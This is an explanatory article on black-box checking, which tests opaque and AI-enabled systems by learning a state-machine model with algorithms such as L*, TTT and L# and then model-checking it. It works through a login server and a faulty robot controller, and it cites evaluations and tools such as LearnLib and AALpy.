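# Black-box checking: testing opaque and AI-enabled systems by learning a model and checking it

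## What problem does black-box checking solve?

Black-box checking is a way to check whether a system meets a stated requirement when the tester has no readable description of how it works inside. A program feeds inputs to the system, records the outputs, and uses these records to build a state machine that imitates the system. A second program searches the state machine for behaviour that breaks the requirement. If it finds any, the tester runs the same inputs on the real system to see whether the violation happens there too. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed the method in 1999. Engineers have since used it mostly on network protocols and embedded controllers, and researchers have tried it on systems that contain trained neural networks.

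*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) gives acceptance testing as one motivation. In an acceptance test, a user has to decide whether a delivered system is good enough without its design or access to its internals. Access to the internals would not always help. The paper's example is a telephone switch with millions of lines of code, where the tester cares about a single feature such as call waiting. Extracting the code for that feature is probably infeasible, and whoever extracts it may make mistakes.

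### A system seen from outside

The system under test is the real system that the tester examines. The tester can only send it inputs, observe its outputs and reset it to its starting condition. For example, a small server might accept four inputs: a correct password, a wrong password, a request to read a file, and a log-out. The tester notices that the same read request sometimes returns data and sometimes a refusal, depending on earlier inputs, so the server must store some information about them.

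A Mealy machine is the simplest useful description of such a thing. It has a finite number of states, one of which is the initial state, and for each state and each input it fixes one output and one next state. The server needs only two states:

| State | Right password | Wrong password | Read | Log out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out (initial) | granted; go to "logged in" | denied; stay | denied; stay | bye; stay |
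| Logged in | granted; stay | denied; stay | data; stay | bye; go to "logged out" |

The problem is difficult because the tester has only the server. If the tester also had this table and could trust it, there would be little left to do.

### Requirements about sequences of events

A specification is a formal statement of what the system may and may not do over time. It is usually much smaller than the system. It might say only that data never goes out before a successful login, with no word on how the server handles anything else. A common language for such statements is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977. LTL adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic, and three of them carry most of the weight here. If each step of a run is one input together with the server's output, they work like this:

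- Always: "always (wrong password → not granted)" means that a wrong password never opens a session.
- Next: "always (log out → next not data)" means that the server's reply to whatever input follows a log-out contains no data.
- Until: "(not data) until granted" means that the server sends no data before it has granted a login.

Some requirements are much easier to test than others because of the difference between safety and liveness properties, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Let P be the set of permitted infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to any run in P. For example, once two processes have entered a section of code that only one may occupy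 at a time, nothing they do later undoes the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to some run in P. Termination is an example, since a program that has run for a week may still stop.

For a tester the difference is practical. One finite recording is enough to prove that a system violates a safety property. No finite recording, taken by itself, can prove that a system violates a liveness property, because the good thing may still be on its way. (A deadline changes this. "Every request gets a reply within five steps" is a safety property, since the sixth step without a reply settles the matter.)

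As Alpern and Schneider point out, the until operator combines a safety requirement, that certain events not occur before some other event, with a liveness requirement, that the other event eventually occur. In the server example, a visitor who never types the right password makes "(not data) until granted" false, although the server has behaved correctly. The sensible requirement there is weak until, which drops the liveness requirement and leaves a pure safety property.

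The 1999 proposal also covers liveness, but only when an upper limit on the system's number of states is known. If the system can repeat a cycle of inputs more times than it has states, it must have passed through the same state twice, so it can repeat the cycle forever. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the method only on safety properties because that limit is so hard to obtain.

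### Why model checking and testing fall short

Model checking automatically searches a model for behaviour that a specification forbids. In the version that Peled and colleagues build on, the checker turns the negation of the requirement into a second automaton, which accepts exactly the forbidden runs. It then runs the two automata in step and checks whether any run belongs to both. Any such run is a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that breaks the requirement. If there is none, the model satisfies the requirement on runs of every length. The checker can establish this in finite time because there are only finitely many pairs of states to visit.

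That is much stronger evidence than any number of successful tests, but it applies to the model, and the telephone switch has no model. An engineer could build one from the standard that the switch is supposed to implement, and the checker might then prove that the standard is sound. However, that model would not include mistakes that programmers made in the switch itself.

Testing has the opposite problem. It runs the real system, so a failed test is a real failure, but a test suite covers only the runs that somebody chose or a random generator produced. Many faults appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. Peled and colleagues give an extreme example, the combination lock automaton, which goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 work on black-box machines. Its states form a sequence. In each state except the last, one input leads to the next state and every other input leads back to the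 start. The machine deadlocks in the last state, so a test finds the fault only if it enters the whole combination without a mistake.

Suppose that such a fault in the login server appeared only after a specific sequence of ten inputs. With four possible inputs at each step, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences of that length. A tester who ran a million of them at random would still have a nearly 40% chance of missing the fault. If the sequence were twenty inputs long, there would be about a trillion possibilities, and random testing would be very unlikely to find the fault.

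Choosing experiments cleverly does not help in the worst case either. If a series of experiments has left out even one possible combination, a faultless machine and a lock with that combination would have given identical answers throughout, so the tester cannot tell them apart. This applies to black-box checking as much as to any other way of testing from outside. The method is still worth having because such locks are, as Peled and colleagues say, rather pathological. A lock looks the same from outside at every stage before the last, whereas ordinary software tends to answer some input differently once it has moved to a new state. A method that records these differences can continue from there instead of starting again.

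Conformance testing is a more systematic kind of testing that derives its tests from a model and looks for differences between the model and the system. It can be thorough, but like model checking it needs a detailed model first. In *Testing and Checking of Finite State Systems*, Yannakakis distinguishes conformance testing, which tests whether a system correctly implements a given machine, from black-box checking, which determines whether it satisfies given requirements. A tester can also derive tests from the requirements, but a requirement such as "no data before login" gives little indication of how to reach the system's less obvious states, where the fault may be.

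Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with a test generator that worked from the requirements alone. They used 48 bugs, each consisting of a system and a requirement it violated. The systems were protocol implementations and industrial controllers, simulated from models that earlier researchers had obtained by automata learning. The generator chose inputs at random but kept track of which ones it had already tried after each sequence. It could run ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. It found 32 of the 48 bugs, but only 17 of them under every one of 50 random seeds. Black-box checking found all 48 under every seed. The choice of bugs favours black-box checking, because the experiment included only those it could find in fewer than a million input steps. Even so, the results give a fair picture of what a tester can do with requirements alone.

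### The 1999 proposal

Peled and colleagues combined three lines of research that had mostly developed separately: automata learning, conformance testing and model checking. Moore posed the problems behind the first two in 1956, when he asked how to reconstruct an unknown machine from experiments and how to check that a black box matches a given design. Dana Angluin published an efficient algorithm in 1987 for learning an automaton by asking questions about it, while work on the second problem grew into conformance testing. Model checking came from a different community, whose researchers started from designs they could read.

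Black-box checking uses automata learning to supply the missing model, which is only a hypothesis about the system and may be wrong. The model checker looks for violations in the hypothesis, and the tester tries each one on the system. When the checker finds none, conformance testing looks for places where the hypothesis and the system differ, and any difference goes back to the learning algorithm. A journal version, *Black Box Checking* (2002), followed three years later.

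Closely related work is called learning-based testing. Pellen and colleagues credit the term to Karl Meinke and say it is arguably the more appropriate name. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), a review of 52 papers, traces the idea further back, to Elaine Weyuker's research in the early 1980s. Weyuker treated testing as a kind of inference, in which tests are adequate if a tester can reconstruct the program from their results. Rahman and Eisty place the 1999 paper among the conceptual introductions to the field. They use the term more broadly than black-box checking, to cover procedural programs as well as systems that react to a stream of inputs, and they leave open what sort of model the tester infers and when to stop.

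Peled and colleagues are explicit that nobody can check a completely hidden structure. Their method rests on four assumptions about the system under test:

- The tester knows the full set of inputs. For the login server these are the four in the table. On a real server each of them stands for a concrete network message, and a layer of software called an adapter translates between the two.
- The tester can always reset the system to its single initial state. There is no undo button, so a tester who wants to try a different continuation has to reset the system and replay the inputs that led to the same point.
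- The system is deterministic. The same inputs after a reset always produce the same outputs.
- The system has at most N states, for some number N that the tester knows. (The paper writes n.)

In the original setting, the system's only output is a signal that shows whether it could accept the last input, and an input that it could not accept leaves its state unchanged. According to the paper, the results are similar for machines with ordinary outputs.

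The last assumption is odd because a tester who cannot see inside a system has no obvious way to count its states. Peled and colleagues relax it by letting N be an upper limit, possibly far above the true number, and by letting it be an estimate of how complicated the system is with respect to the requirement being checked. For example, a huge telephone switch may behave like a small machine with respect to call waiting. They also allow for a tester who has no limit and runs the method for as long as time permits, with a guarantee that depends on the time spent. Pellen and colleagues call such assumptions typically unrealistic, so they prefer to judge the method by how quickly it finds bugs.

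### What "AI-enabled" adds

The telephone switch is opaque partly because the tester lacks the access or patience to read code that somebody wrote. With a trained neural network, the tester may have the complete file and still learn nothing useful from it, because it consists of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "keep the current below the limit".

Such a network usually sits inside a good deal of conventional software. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, give the example of a controller for an electric motor. In the traditional design, blocks with an explicit control law compute the current, and further blocks cap it. In the AI-enabled design one learned block takes the place of the control law, and the software around it stays as it was. They count a controller as AI-enabled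 if a learned component of this kind realises its control law, and they compared 31 such models with 31 traditional ones. In both groups the scaffolding that organises the subsystems made up around 70 per cent of the controller, and the core control logic took up very little. Blocks that enforce limits had largely disappeared from the AI-enabled models, although the practitioners in their survey expected to find them. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety had moved from visible structure into whatever the training had instilled, where an engineer can no longer trace it. (Their category is a broad one. 23 of the 31 AI-enabled controllers use deep reinforcement learning, but five use fuzzy logic, whose rules a person can often read.)

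A method that needs only inputs and outputs looks attractive for this sort of system. The tester can treat the whole controller, trained block and conventional software together, as the system under test and state the requirement in terms of what the motor does. But the four assumptions still apply, and some are harder to satisfy here. A motor controller's inputs and outputs are continuous, so someone has to divide them into a finite number of classes before a Mealy machine can describe the behaviour. The limit on the number of states is also harder to justify. A programmer who implements a login protocol more or less writes a small state machine, but training gives no such reason to expect that a small one exists. Success on protocol software is therefore weak evidence that the method will succeed on a trained controller.

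## How does it build a state machine from inputs and outputs?

The usual starting point is L* (pronounced "L star"), an algorithm that Angluin published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It relies on two kinds of question. An output query resets the system, feeds it a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. An equivalence query proposes a hypothesis and asks whether it behaves exactly like the system. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, which here means an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the system give different outputs. (Such a counterexample need not break any requirement, because the learning algorithm knows nothing about the specification.)

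Angluin calls whoever answers both kinds of question a "minimally adequate teacher", and L* relies on those answers being correct. Testers can answer output queries by running the system under test. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box with certainty, so in practice testers use conformance tests instead.

Angluin designed L* for automata that accept or reject a sequence, so her output queries are membership queries, answered yes or no. The main difference in the version for Mealy machines is that the answer is a sequence of outputs. According to the survey article *Model learning*, researchers have found faster algorithms since 1987, but the most efficient ones in use still follow Angluin's scheme of asking two kinds of question.

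### A robot controller with a fault

Take an invented controller for a small robot. It accepts three inputs, go (g), obstacle (o) and clear (c), and answers each with a command to the wheels, which is either stop or move. It has three states:

| State | go | obstacle | clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | stop; go to B | stop; go to C | stop; stay |
| B | move; stay | stop; go to C | stop; stay |
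| C | stop; go to A | stop; stay | stop; go to A |

In state A the robot is idle. The first "go" only gets it ready, and each "go" after that moves it. An obstacle report takes the controller to state C, and "clear" takes it back to A. The fault is in the "go" column of the last row. When the controller receives "go" in state C, it correctly keeps the robot still, but it also switches to A when it should stay in C, so it loses its record of the obstacle.

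The learner, the program that runs L*, has the list of three inputs and a controller it can run and reset, but it does not have this table.

### Prefixes and suffixes

The learner cannot observe states directly, so it has to define them by inputs and outputs. Two input sequences lead to the same state if every continuation, meaning any further sequence of inputs, produces the same outputs after both. There are infinitely many continuations, so the learner tries a few and treats two sequences as equivalent until a continuation produces different outputs. That difference proves that the sequences lead to different states, because a deterministic system in a given state always produces the same outputs for the same inputs.

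L* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, an input sequence that takes the system from its initial state to some other point. Each column belongs to a suffix, a continuation the learner tries from there. To fill a cell, the learner resets the system, sends the prefix followed by the suffix, and records the outputs that the suffix produced. *DroidStar* (2017), a paper on learning how Android classes behave, defines the cell's contents more formally as the end of the output sequence, with one output for each input in the suffix.

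The table has an upper and a lower part. The prefixes in the upper part stand for states of the future hypothesis. The lower part contains every upper prefix extended by one input, and its rows determine where each transition leads.

For the robot the learner begins with the empty prefix in the upper part, and with the three single inputs as suffixes. The lower part then consists of g, o and c. After the prefix g, another "go" produces "move", whereas after the empty prefix "go" produces "stop". No upper row matches the row for g, so the learner moves g to the upper part and adds its three continuations, gg, go and gc, to the lower part (here "go" is short for g followed by o). This gives the first complete table, with 7 rows and 21 cells:

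| Part | Prefix | g | o | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | stop | stop | stop |
| Upper | g | move | stop | stop |
| Lower | o | stop | stop | stop |
| Lower | c | stop | stop | stop |
| Lower | gg | move | stop | stop |
| Lower | go | stop | stop | stop |
| Lower | gc | move | stop | stop |

The learner may build a hypothesis once the table has two properties, which *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) defines for Mealy machines as follows:

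- The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. Otherwise there would be a transition with nowhere to go. To repair the table, the learner moves the unmatched prefix to the upper part, as it did with g.
- The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the learner appends the same input to both. Otherwise the same transition would have two different targets. To repair the table, the learner adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

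The robot's table is closed because each of the five lower rows equals one of the two upper rows. It is also consistent because the two upper rows differ.

### Reading off the hypothesis

Each distinct upper row becomes a state. The cells of that row give the outputs for the single inputs. To find where an input leads, the learner appends it to the state's prefix and looks for the upper row that matches. For example, the prefix o has the same row as the empty prefix, so an obstacle report in the initial state appears to leave the controller where it was. The result has only two states:

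| State | go | obstacle | clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefix: empty) | stop; go to 2 | stop; stay | stop; stay |
| 2 (prefix: g) | move; stay | stop; go to 1 | stop; stay |

This hypothesis agrees with all 21 cells, but it is wrong because it merges A and C into state 1. The empty prefix leads to A and the prefix o leads to C, and in both states the controller outputs "stop" for any single input. However, "go" leads from A to B and from C to A. A run has to continue beyond the first "go" to show this difference, and every suffix in the table is only one input long. The learner therefore needs a longer suffix, which it can find only from a counterexample.

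### What a counterexample adds

The login server could have one more rule. After a logged-out visitor enters two wrong passwords without a right one in between, it refuses every password from then on. The server would then have four states, because it must also remember a first wrong password and the lockout. With the four single inputs as suffixes, L* still learns the original two-state machine, because each single input gets the same answer after one wrong password as after a reset.

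Suppose the equivalence query returns this counterexample: right password, log out, read, wrong password, read, wrong password, read, right password. The hypothesis predicts that the server grants access after the last password, but the real server denies it. Most of these inputs are irrelevant, and the learner has to find the step where the hypothesis goes wrong. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed in 1993 how to find it with a binary search.

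The learner takes some number of inputs from the start of the counterexample and replaces them with the prefix of the state that the hypothesis reaches after them. It sends the new sequence to the server and looks at the last output. If it replaces nothing, it has the counterexample itself, which ends in "denied". If it replaces everything except the last input, only the right password remains, and the server grants it as predicted. Somewhere in between the answer must change, and the learner halves the interval until it finds the place. In this run each replacement after the first ends in the logged-out state, whose prefix is empty, so the replaced inputs simply disappear:

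| Inputs replaced | Sequence sent after the reset | Last output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | read, wrong, read, right | granted |
| 2 | read, wrong, read, wrong, read, right | denied |
| 3 | wrong, read, wrong, read, right | denied |

The answer changes between three replaced inputs and four, and those two sequences differ only by an extra wrong password at the start of one. So "read, wrong, read, right" ends differently after one wrong password than after a reset, although the hypothesis treats the two situations as the same state. The learner adds this sequence to the table as a new suffix. The row for "wrong" now matches no upper row, so the learner moves it up and gains a third state. When it fills in the continuations, it also finds a fourth state, the lockout, because after two wrong passwords the server denies even the right one. With these two states, both found from a single counterexample,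 the machine is correct.

Angluin's original L* treats counterexamples differently. It adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, according to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025). Consistency then becomes important because several upper prefixes may have equal rows. In the server example, the empty prefix and "right, log out, read, wrong" have equal rows at first. Appending a wrong password to each gives prefixes with different rows, because the server then grants the right password in one case and denies it in the other. The algorithm fixes this inconsistency by adding the suffix "wrong, right".

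Both treatments lead to the same four states, but the original ends with a table of 37 rows and the binary search with one of 17, each with 5 columns. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the binary search for its own version of L* and adds only the suffix. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) points out another advantage of keeping the upper part this small. Because it has exactly one prefix per state, the table is always consistent and the learner never has to check consistency.

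### How many questions it takes

Let n be the number of states in the smallest Mealy machine that behaves like the system, p the number of inputs, and m the length of the longest counterexample.

If the system has n states, the learner needs at most n − 1 counterexamples to correct its hypothesis. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, so the hypothesis never has more than n states. It starts with at least one, and each counterexample adds at least one more.

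The number of output queries is on the order of p n² + n log m. The first term comes from the transitions. There are p transitions out of each of n states, and the learner has to compare the target of each one with up to n − 1 other states. The second term comes from the binary searches, each of which takes about log m runs. For a counterexample of a thousand inputs that means about ten runs, whereas the original L* needs a number proportional to m. (A table that starts with all p single inputs as columns can also require up to p²n cells, which matters if there are more inputs than states.)

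*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) also counts individual inputs, because longer queries take more time. Its bound is on the order of p m n² + n m log m, if n grows no faster than m. Long counterexamples therefore slow learning down even with a binary search, since the learner may have to send long suffixes repeatedly.

All these bounds leave out the work of answering equivalence queries, so they don't show that L* can learn a combination lock efficiently. If the hypothesis lacks the lock's last state, any counterexample has to contain the whole combination, so the "teacher" must already have found it. L* has no efficient way to find counterexamples itself, although it is efficient at turning them into states.

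On real protocol software, the learner usually needs far fewer queries than in the worst case. Vaandrager and colleagues learned models of SSH, TCP and TLS implementations and of bank cards, the largest with n = 66 states and p = 13 inputs. Their algorithm needed between pn and 4pn output queries. For a machine of that size, this range is 858 to 3,432, whereas pn² is 56,628. Evidently, most transitions lead to states that one or two short experiments can identify. The same efficiency isn't guaranteed for a system whose states can be told apart only by long input sequences.

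### What TTT and L# change

An observation table wastes queries because every new suffix adds a cell to every row, even where the learner can already tell the states apart. Many later algorithms replace the table with a discrimination tree. To identify a state, the learner sends the suffix at the root, follows the branch for the output it observes, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf, which stands for a state. It sends only the suffixes on that path. The KV algorithm, named after Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, introduced this idea in the 1990s.

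A discrimination tree does not remove unnecessary inputs from suffixes. In "read, wrong, read, right", for example, the two read requests serve no purpose, but the learner would send them every time it used the suffix. If the counterexample came from a log of several days' operation, the suffix could be thousands of inputs long.

The TTT algorithm, introduced in *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014), addresses this problem. It extracts only the essential information from a counterexample, and its memory use grows linearly, which Isberner and colleagues describe as optimal. *Tutorial* (Howar, Isberner and Steffen, 2014) describes the three trees it uses. One holds a single prefix for each state, another is the discrimination tree, and the third holds the suffixes, storing any shared ending only once.

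TTT treats a long suffix from a counterexample as temporary. It replaces the suffix as soon as it can build a shorter one by putting a single input in front of a suffix it already has. In the server example, the suffix "right" separates the lockout from the state after one wrong password. One wrong password takes the server from the initial state to that state, and a second takes it to the lockout. So "wrong, right" separates the initial state from the state after one wrong password, and the learner can discard the longer suffix with the read requests.

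L# ("L sharp"), the algorithm of Vaandrager and colleagues, stores all runs so far in an observation tree instead of a table or discrimination tree. Each input sequence that the learner has tried leads to its own node in the tree. Two nodes are "apart" if some sequence tried from both produced different outputs, which means they must belong to different states of the system. The learner keeps a basis, a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, and a frontier, which contains the nodes one step beyond the basis. When a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it represents a new state and joins the basis. When more than one basis node could still match it, the learner picks two of them and runs a sequence that separates them from the frontier node, and the output rules out at least one of the two.

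On the robot controller, L# could proceed like this:

1. The learner sends g, o and c, each after a reset. All three outputs are "stop", so the first hypothesis has a single state in which the robot never moves.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample gg, which ends in "move". The node after g is therefore apart from the start and joins the basis.
3. The learner tries the two inputs it has not yet tried after g, namely o and c.
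4. There are now five frontier nodes, after o, c, gg, go and gc. The input g separates the two basis nodes, so the learner sends one more g after each of the five.

L# reaches the same two-state hypothesis as before, after 10 output queries and one counterexample. L* filled 21 cells, though a careful implementation would need only 15 runs for them, since a longer run also gives the answers for its prefixes. L# skipped the ten cells in the lower rows for the suffixes o and c, which contain only "stop". But it needed a counterexample to detect that the robot can move at all, which L* detected without one. L# has the same worst-case bound as L* with binary search.

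Vaandrager and colleagues also describe a variant that uses adaptive distinguishing sequences, in which each input depends on the previous output. In their example with five known states, the learner first sends the input a. One of the three possible outputs identifies the state immediately. The other two leave two candidates each, and a second input decides between them. This takes a single run, while fixed sequences would need at least two.

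The experiments compared both versions of L# with TTT, with L* using binary search, and with ADT, an earlier algorithm that also uses adaptive sequences. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. L* sent the most inputs during learning. Plain L# was no better than TTT or ADT, but adaptive L# was among the fastest on every model. The total number of inputs, including those used in conformance tests, was similar for all the algorithms. The choice of learner therefore seems to matter less than the learning inputs alone suggest, at least on protocol models of this size.

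L# is simple but uses a lot of memory, because it keeps every run in a tree. The prototype handled machines with hundreds of states but failed on an industrial controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

### Which algorithms the tools use

The two main open-source libraries are LearnLib, written in Java, and AALpy, written in Python. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025), in *LearnLib*, who develop the former, name AALpy as the only other tool they know of that still has active development. They list several tools whose development stopped when a researcher or group moved on. The libraries overlap in the algorithms they offer for deterministic systems:

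| Algorithm | How it separates states | LearnLib | AALpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | Observation table | Yes | Yes |
| KV | Discrimination tree | Yes | Yes |
| TTT | Discrimination tree with short suffixes | Yes | No |
| ADT | Adaptive sequences | Yes | No |
| L# | Observation tree, optionally with adaptive sequences | Yes | Yes |
| hW | Sequences that work without a reset | No | Yes |

LearnLib also contains newer versions of L* and TTT that postpone splitting states as long as possible. Frohme and colleagues recommend TTT when counterexamples come from a monitor that watches a running system, because a monitor may detect a problem only after days of operation. According to the documentation in AALpy's *An active automata learning library*, KV usually needs far fewer interactions with the system than L*. The hW algorithm is useful when the tester cannot easily restart the device.

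Both libraries concentrate on active learning, in which the learner chooses its own inputs, but AALpy also supports passive learning from existing logs. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the program arranges the recorded runs in a tree and then merges pairs of nodes as long as their recorded outputs do not contradict each other. L# builds a hypothesis in a similar way, but it can run an experiment to fill a gap, and a passive learner cannot. If nobody pressed "go" in front of an obstacle while the robot was recording its log, no passive algorithm can discover what the controller does in that case.

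Karl Meinke also used merging, but in an active learner. His algorithms start by treating all sequences as different and merge them later, whereas L* starts by treating them as the same. Vaandrager and colleagues note that Meinke reports better performance in testing, although the number of queries can grow exponentially in the worst case.

For their 2026 evaluation of black-box checking, Pellen and colleagues chose AALpy's version of L# because earlier comparisons had found it competitive. They used adaptive sequences, AALpy's default, for most systems. For 30 models of industrial controllers from a 2019 verification contest, they used fixed sequences instead. These models had 433 states on average, and adaptive sequences made updating the hypothesis considerably slower on them.

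## How do learning, model checking and testing work together?

L* and its successors need answers to equivalence queries, and black-box checking uses a model checker and a conformance tester to provide them. The model checker first searches the hypothesis for violations of the specification. If it predicts a violation that the system does not show, the learner can use it as a counterexample to the hypothesis. Conformance testing runs only when the model checker finds no violation.

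### The loop

1. **Learn.** The learner runs output queries until it can build a hypothesis.
2. **Check.** The model checker searches the hypothesis for a run that the specification forbids. If it finds one, the loop continues with step 3, otherwise with step 4.
3. **Try the prediction.** The tester resets the system and sends it the inputs of the predicted violation. If the outputs match the prediction, the system violates the specification, and the tester reports a fault together with the inputs that trigger it. If they do not match, the counterexample is spurious. The learner uses it to refine the hypothesis, and the loop returns to step 1.
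4. **Test.** Conformance tests compare the hypothesis with the system. If a test shows a difference, the learner uses it in the same way and the loop returns to step 1. If no test does, the loop stops and reports that it found no violation.

Step 2 comes before step 4 because it takes less work. The model checker uses only the hypothesis, so it needs some computing time but no queries, and a single run of the system then settles whether its prediction is right. A round of conformance tests can take thousands of runs. In the 1999 version, Peled and colleagues also start step 4 with the tests that take the least work. They first assume that the system has no more states than the hypothesis, then at most one more, and so on up to the limit N.

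The limit on counterexamples for L* also applies here, so the loop returns to step 1 at most n − 1 times for a system with n states.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) groups the steps into three phases called learning, synthesis and validation. Synthesis is the search in step 2, and validation covers the runs in steps 3 and 4. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) notes that the hypothesis gives the method an advantage over ordinary testing by letting the tester reuse earlier results.

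### Searching for a forbidden run

After an obstacle report, the robot from the previous section must not move until its controller receives "clear". In LTL, this requirement is "always (obstacle → ((not move) weak until clear))".

To check it, the model checker needs a small automaton that reads a run step by step and recognises when the run has become forbidden. Three states are enough here:

- **Free** is the initial state. An obstacle report leads to "blocked".
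- **Blocked** means that the controller has received an obstacle report and no "clear" since. "Clear" leads back to "free", and any other step in which the robot moves leads to "bad".
- **Bad** means that the run has violated the requirement. The automaton never leaves this state.

The automaton also goes directly from "free" to "bad" if the robot responds to the obstacle report itself with a move. All other steps leave the state unchanged.

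The model checker then combines this automaton with the hypothesis to form their product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the hypothesis and q a state of the automaton. If an input takes the hypothesis from s to s′, and the automaton goes from q to q′ when it reads that input and the resulting output, the product goes from (s, q) to (s′, q′). The hypothesis violates the requirement exactly when some path from the initial pair reaches a pair whose automaton state is "bad".

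The first hypothesis for the robot had two states and predicted a move only for "go" in state 2. Together with the three states of the automaton this gives six pairs, and the search finds the following path:

| Input | Predicted output | State of the hypothesis | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | free |
| obstacle | stop | 1 | blocked |
| go | stop | 2 | blocked |
| go | move | 2 | bad |

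The first column is the counterexample, abbreviated o g g. A breadth-first search, which tries all paths of one length before any longer ones, always finds a shortest counterexample. Katoen (2007), in *Model Checking Regular Safety Properties*, uses depth-first search, which is just as reliable but may return a longer one. He says the computation needed is proportional to the size of the system model times the size of the automaton, counting both states and transitions. Often only a few of the pairs are reachable. In his example, a traffic light with four phases may turn red only immediately after yellow. The automaton has three states, so there are twelve pairs, but the search reaches only four of them and none is bad.

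This simple search works only because the requirement is a safety property. For a liveness property, the model checker must find a cycle that the system could repeat forever, and such a cycle is much harder to test on a real system. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (1999) studied how to exploit this difference. They call a finite beginning that already proves a violation a "bad prefix".

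In the worst case, the size of an automaton that recognises all bad prefixes is doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. Kupferman and Vardi avoid this by requiring only that the automaton recognise at least one bad prefix of every violating run. For the robot, this would allow an automaton that reports the violation one step after the forbidden move. It would still catch every violation, since a run can always continue for another step, but the counterexample would be one input longer. Kupferman and Vardi show that, for the safety formulas people normally write, such an automaton is as easy to build as the standard one that model checkers use for LTL.

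In real protocols, one input can trigger several outputs. A server for DTLS, an encryption protocol related to TLS, may answer a single client message with five of its own. Pellen and colleagues therefore split each transition of the hypothesis into steps, one for the input and then one for each output. Their specifications are automata that accept the allowed runs. To get an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden runs, they send every missing transition to an extra rejecting state and then swap accepting and rejecting states.

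An engineer can also write the automaton for the forbidden behaviour directly. *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) does this for security protocols. One of its automata describes a DTLS server that asks the client for a certificate and then completes the handshake without receiving one. The automaton has an initial state, a state for "certificate requested" and a state for the bug. It also needs a transition back to the initial state when the handshake restarts, because otherwise a request from an abandoned handshake could cause a false alarm. Such details are easy to forget, and the loop cannot find these omissions, because running a counterexample on the system shows whether the system really behaves that way, but not whether the engineer was right to forbid it.

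### From a wrong prediction to a real fault

The hypothesis predicts "stop, stop, move" for the inputs o g g, but the real controller outputs "stop, stop, stop" when the tester sends it these inputs. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the tester has not yet found a fault.

The learner now looks for the step at which the hypothesis went wrong. In the hypothesis, the controller is in the same state after o as after a reset, so g g should produce the same outputs both times. But it produces "stop, move" after a reset and "stop, stop" after o. The sequence g g is therefore the longer suffix that the table lacked, and it separates A, the idle state, from C, the state after an obstacle report.

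With g g as a fourth column, the row for o no longer matches any upper row, so the learner moves it up and adds its three continuations, o g, o o and o c. Once it has filled in the new cells, the table is closed and the hypothesis has three states. It is now identical to the real controller, including the fault, and the model checker finds a new path to a bad pair:

| Input | Predicted output | State of the hypothesis | State of the automaton |
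|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | free |
| obstacle | stop | C | blocked |
| go | stop | A | blocked |
| go | stop | B | blocked |
| go | move | B | bad |

The controller responds to o g g g with "stop, stop, stop, move", as predicted, so the tester can report the fault. The third line of the table helps explain the fault. After one "go", the controller is back in its idle state, but the automaton is still waiting for "clear".

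The loop needed no conformance tests to find this fault, because running the spurious counterexample once on the system was enough for the learner to discover a missing state.

The spurious counterexample would also have appeared with a faultless controller. Suppose a programmer corrects the transition so that the controller stays in C on "go". L* first learns the same wrong two-state machine, and the same spurious counterexample reveals state C. This time only three pairs are reachable: (A, free), (B, free) and (C, blocked). None is bad, so the loop moves on to conformance testing.

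A hypothesis can also pass the check because it is too simple. In the single-state hypothesis that L# built first, the robot never moves, which satisfies the requirement, so the model checker finds no violation. The learner builds the two-state hypothesis, with its useful wrong prediction, only after a conformance test shows that g g produces a move.

### What a runtime monitor adds

The final run in the example was unnecessary, because the learner had already sent o g g g to the controller when it filled in the cell for the prefix o g and the suffix g g. That cell contains the outputs for the suffix, "stop, move". The learner used the entry only to show that the controller behaves after o g as it does after a reset. It has no access to the requirement, so it could not identify the move as forbidden.

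A runtime monitor can detect the fault before the learner has finished the table. It is the same three-state automaton as before, but it reads the real inputs and outputs of every query from the reset onwards. During that query it goes from "free" to "blocked", stays there for two steps and reaches "bad" with the fourth output, when the tester could have reported the fault. The monitor needs no extra queries, because it only checks runs that take place anyway.

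Pellen and colleagues describe the monitor as a minor extension of the 1999 method, which already includes the idea for the simplest requirements. Peled and colleagues write that if a certain error signal must never occur, the sensible approach is to look for it at every point during the test.

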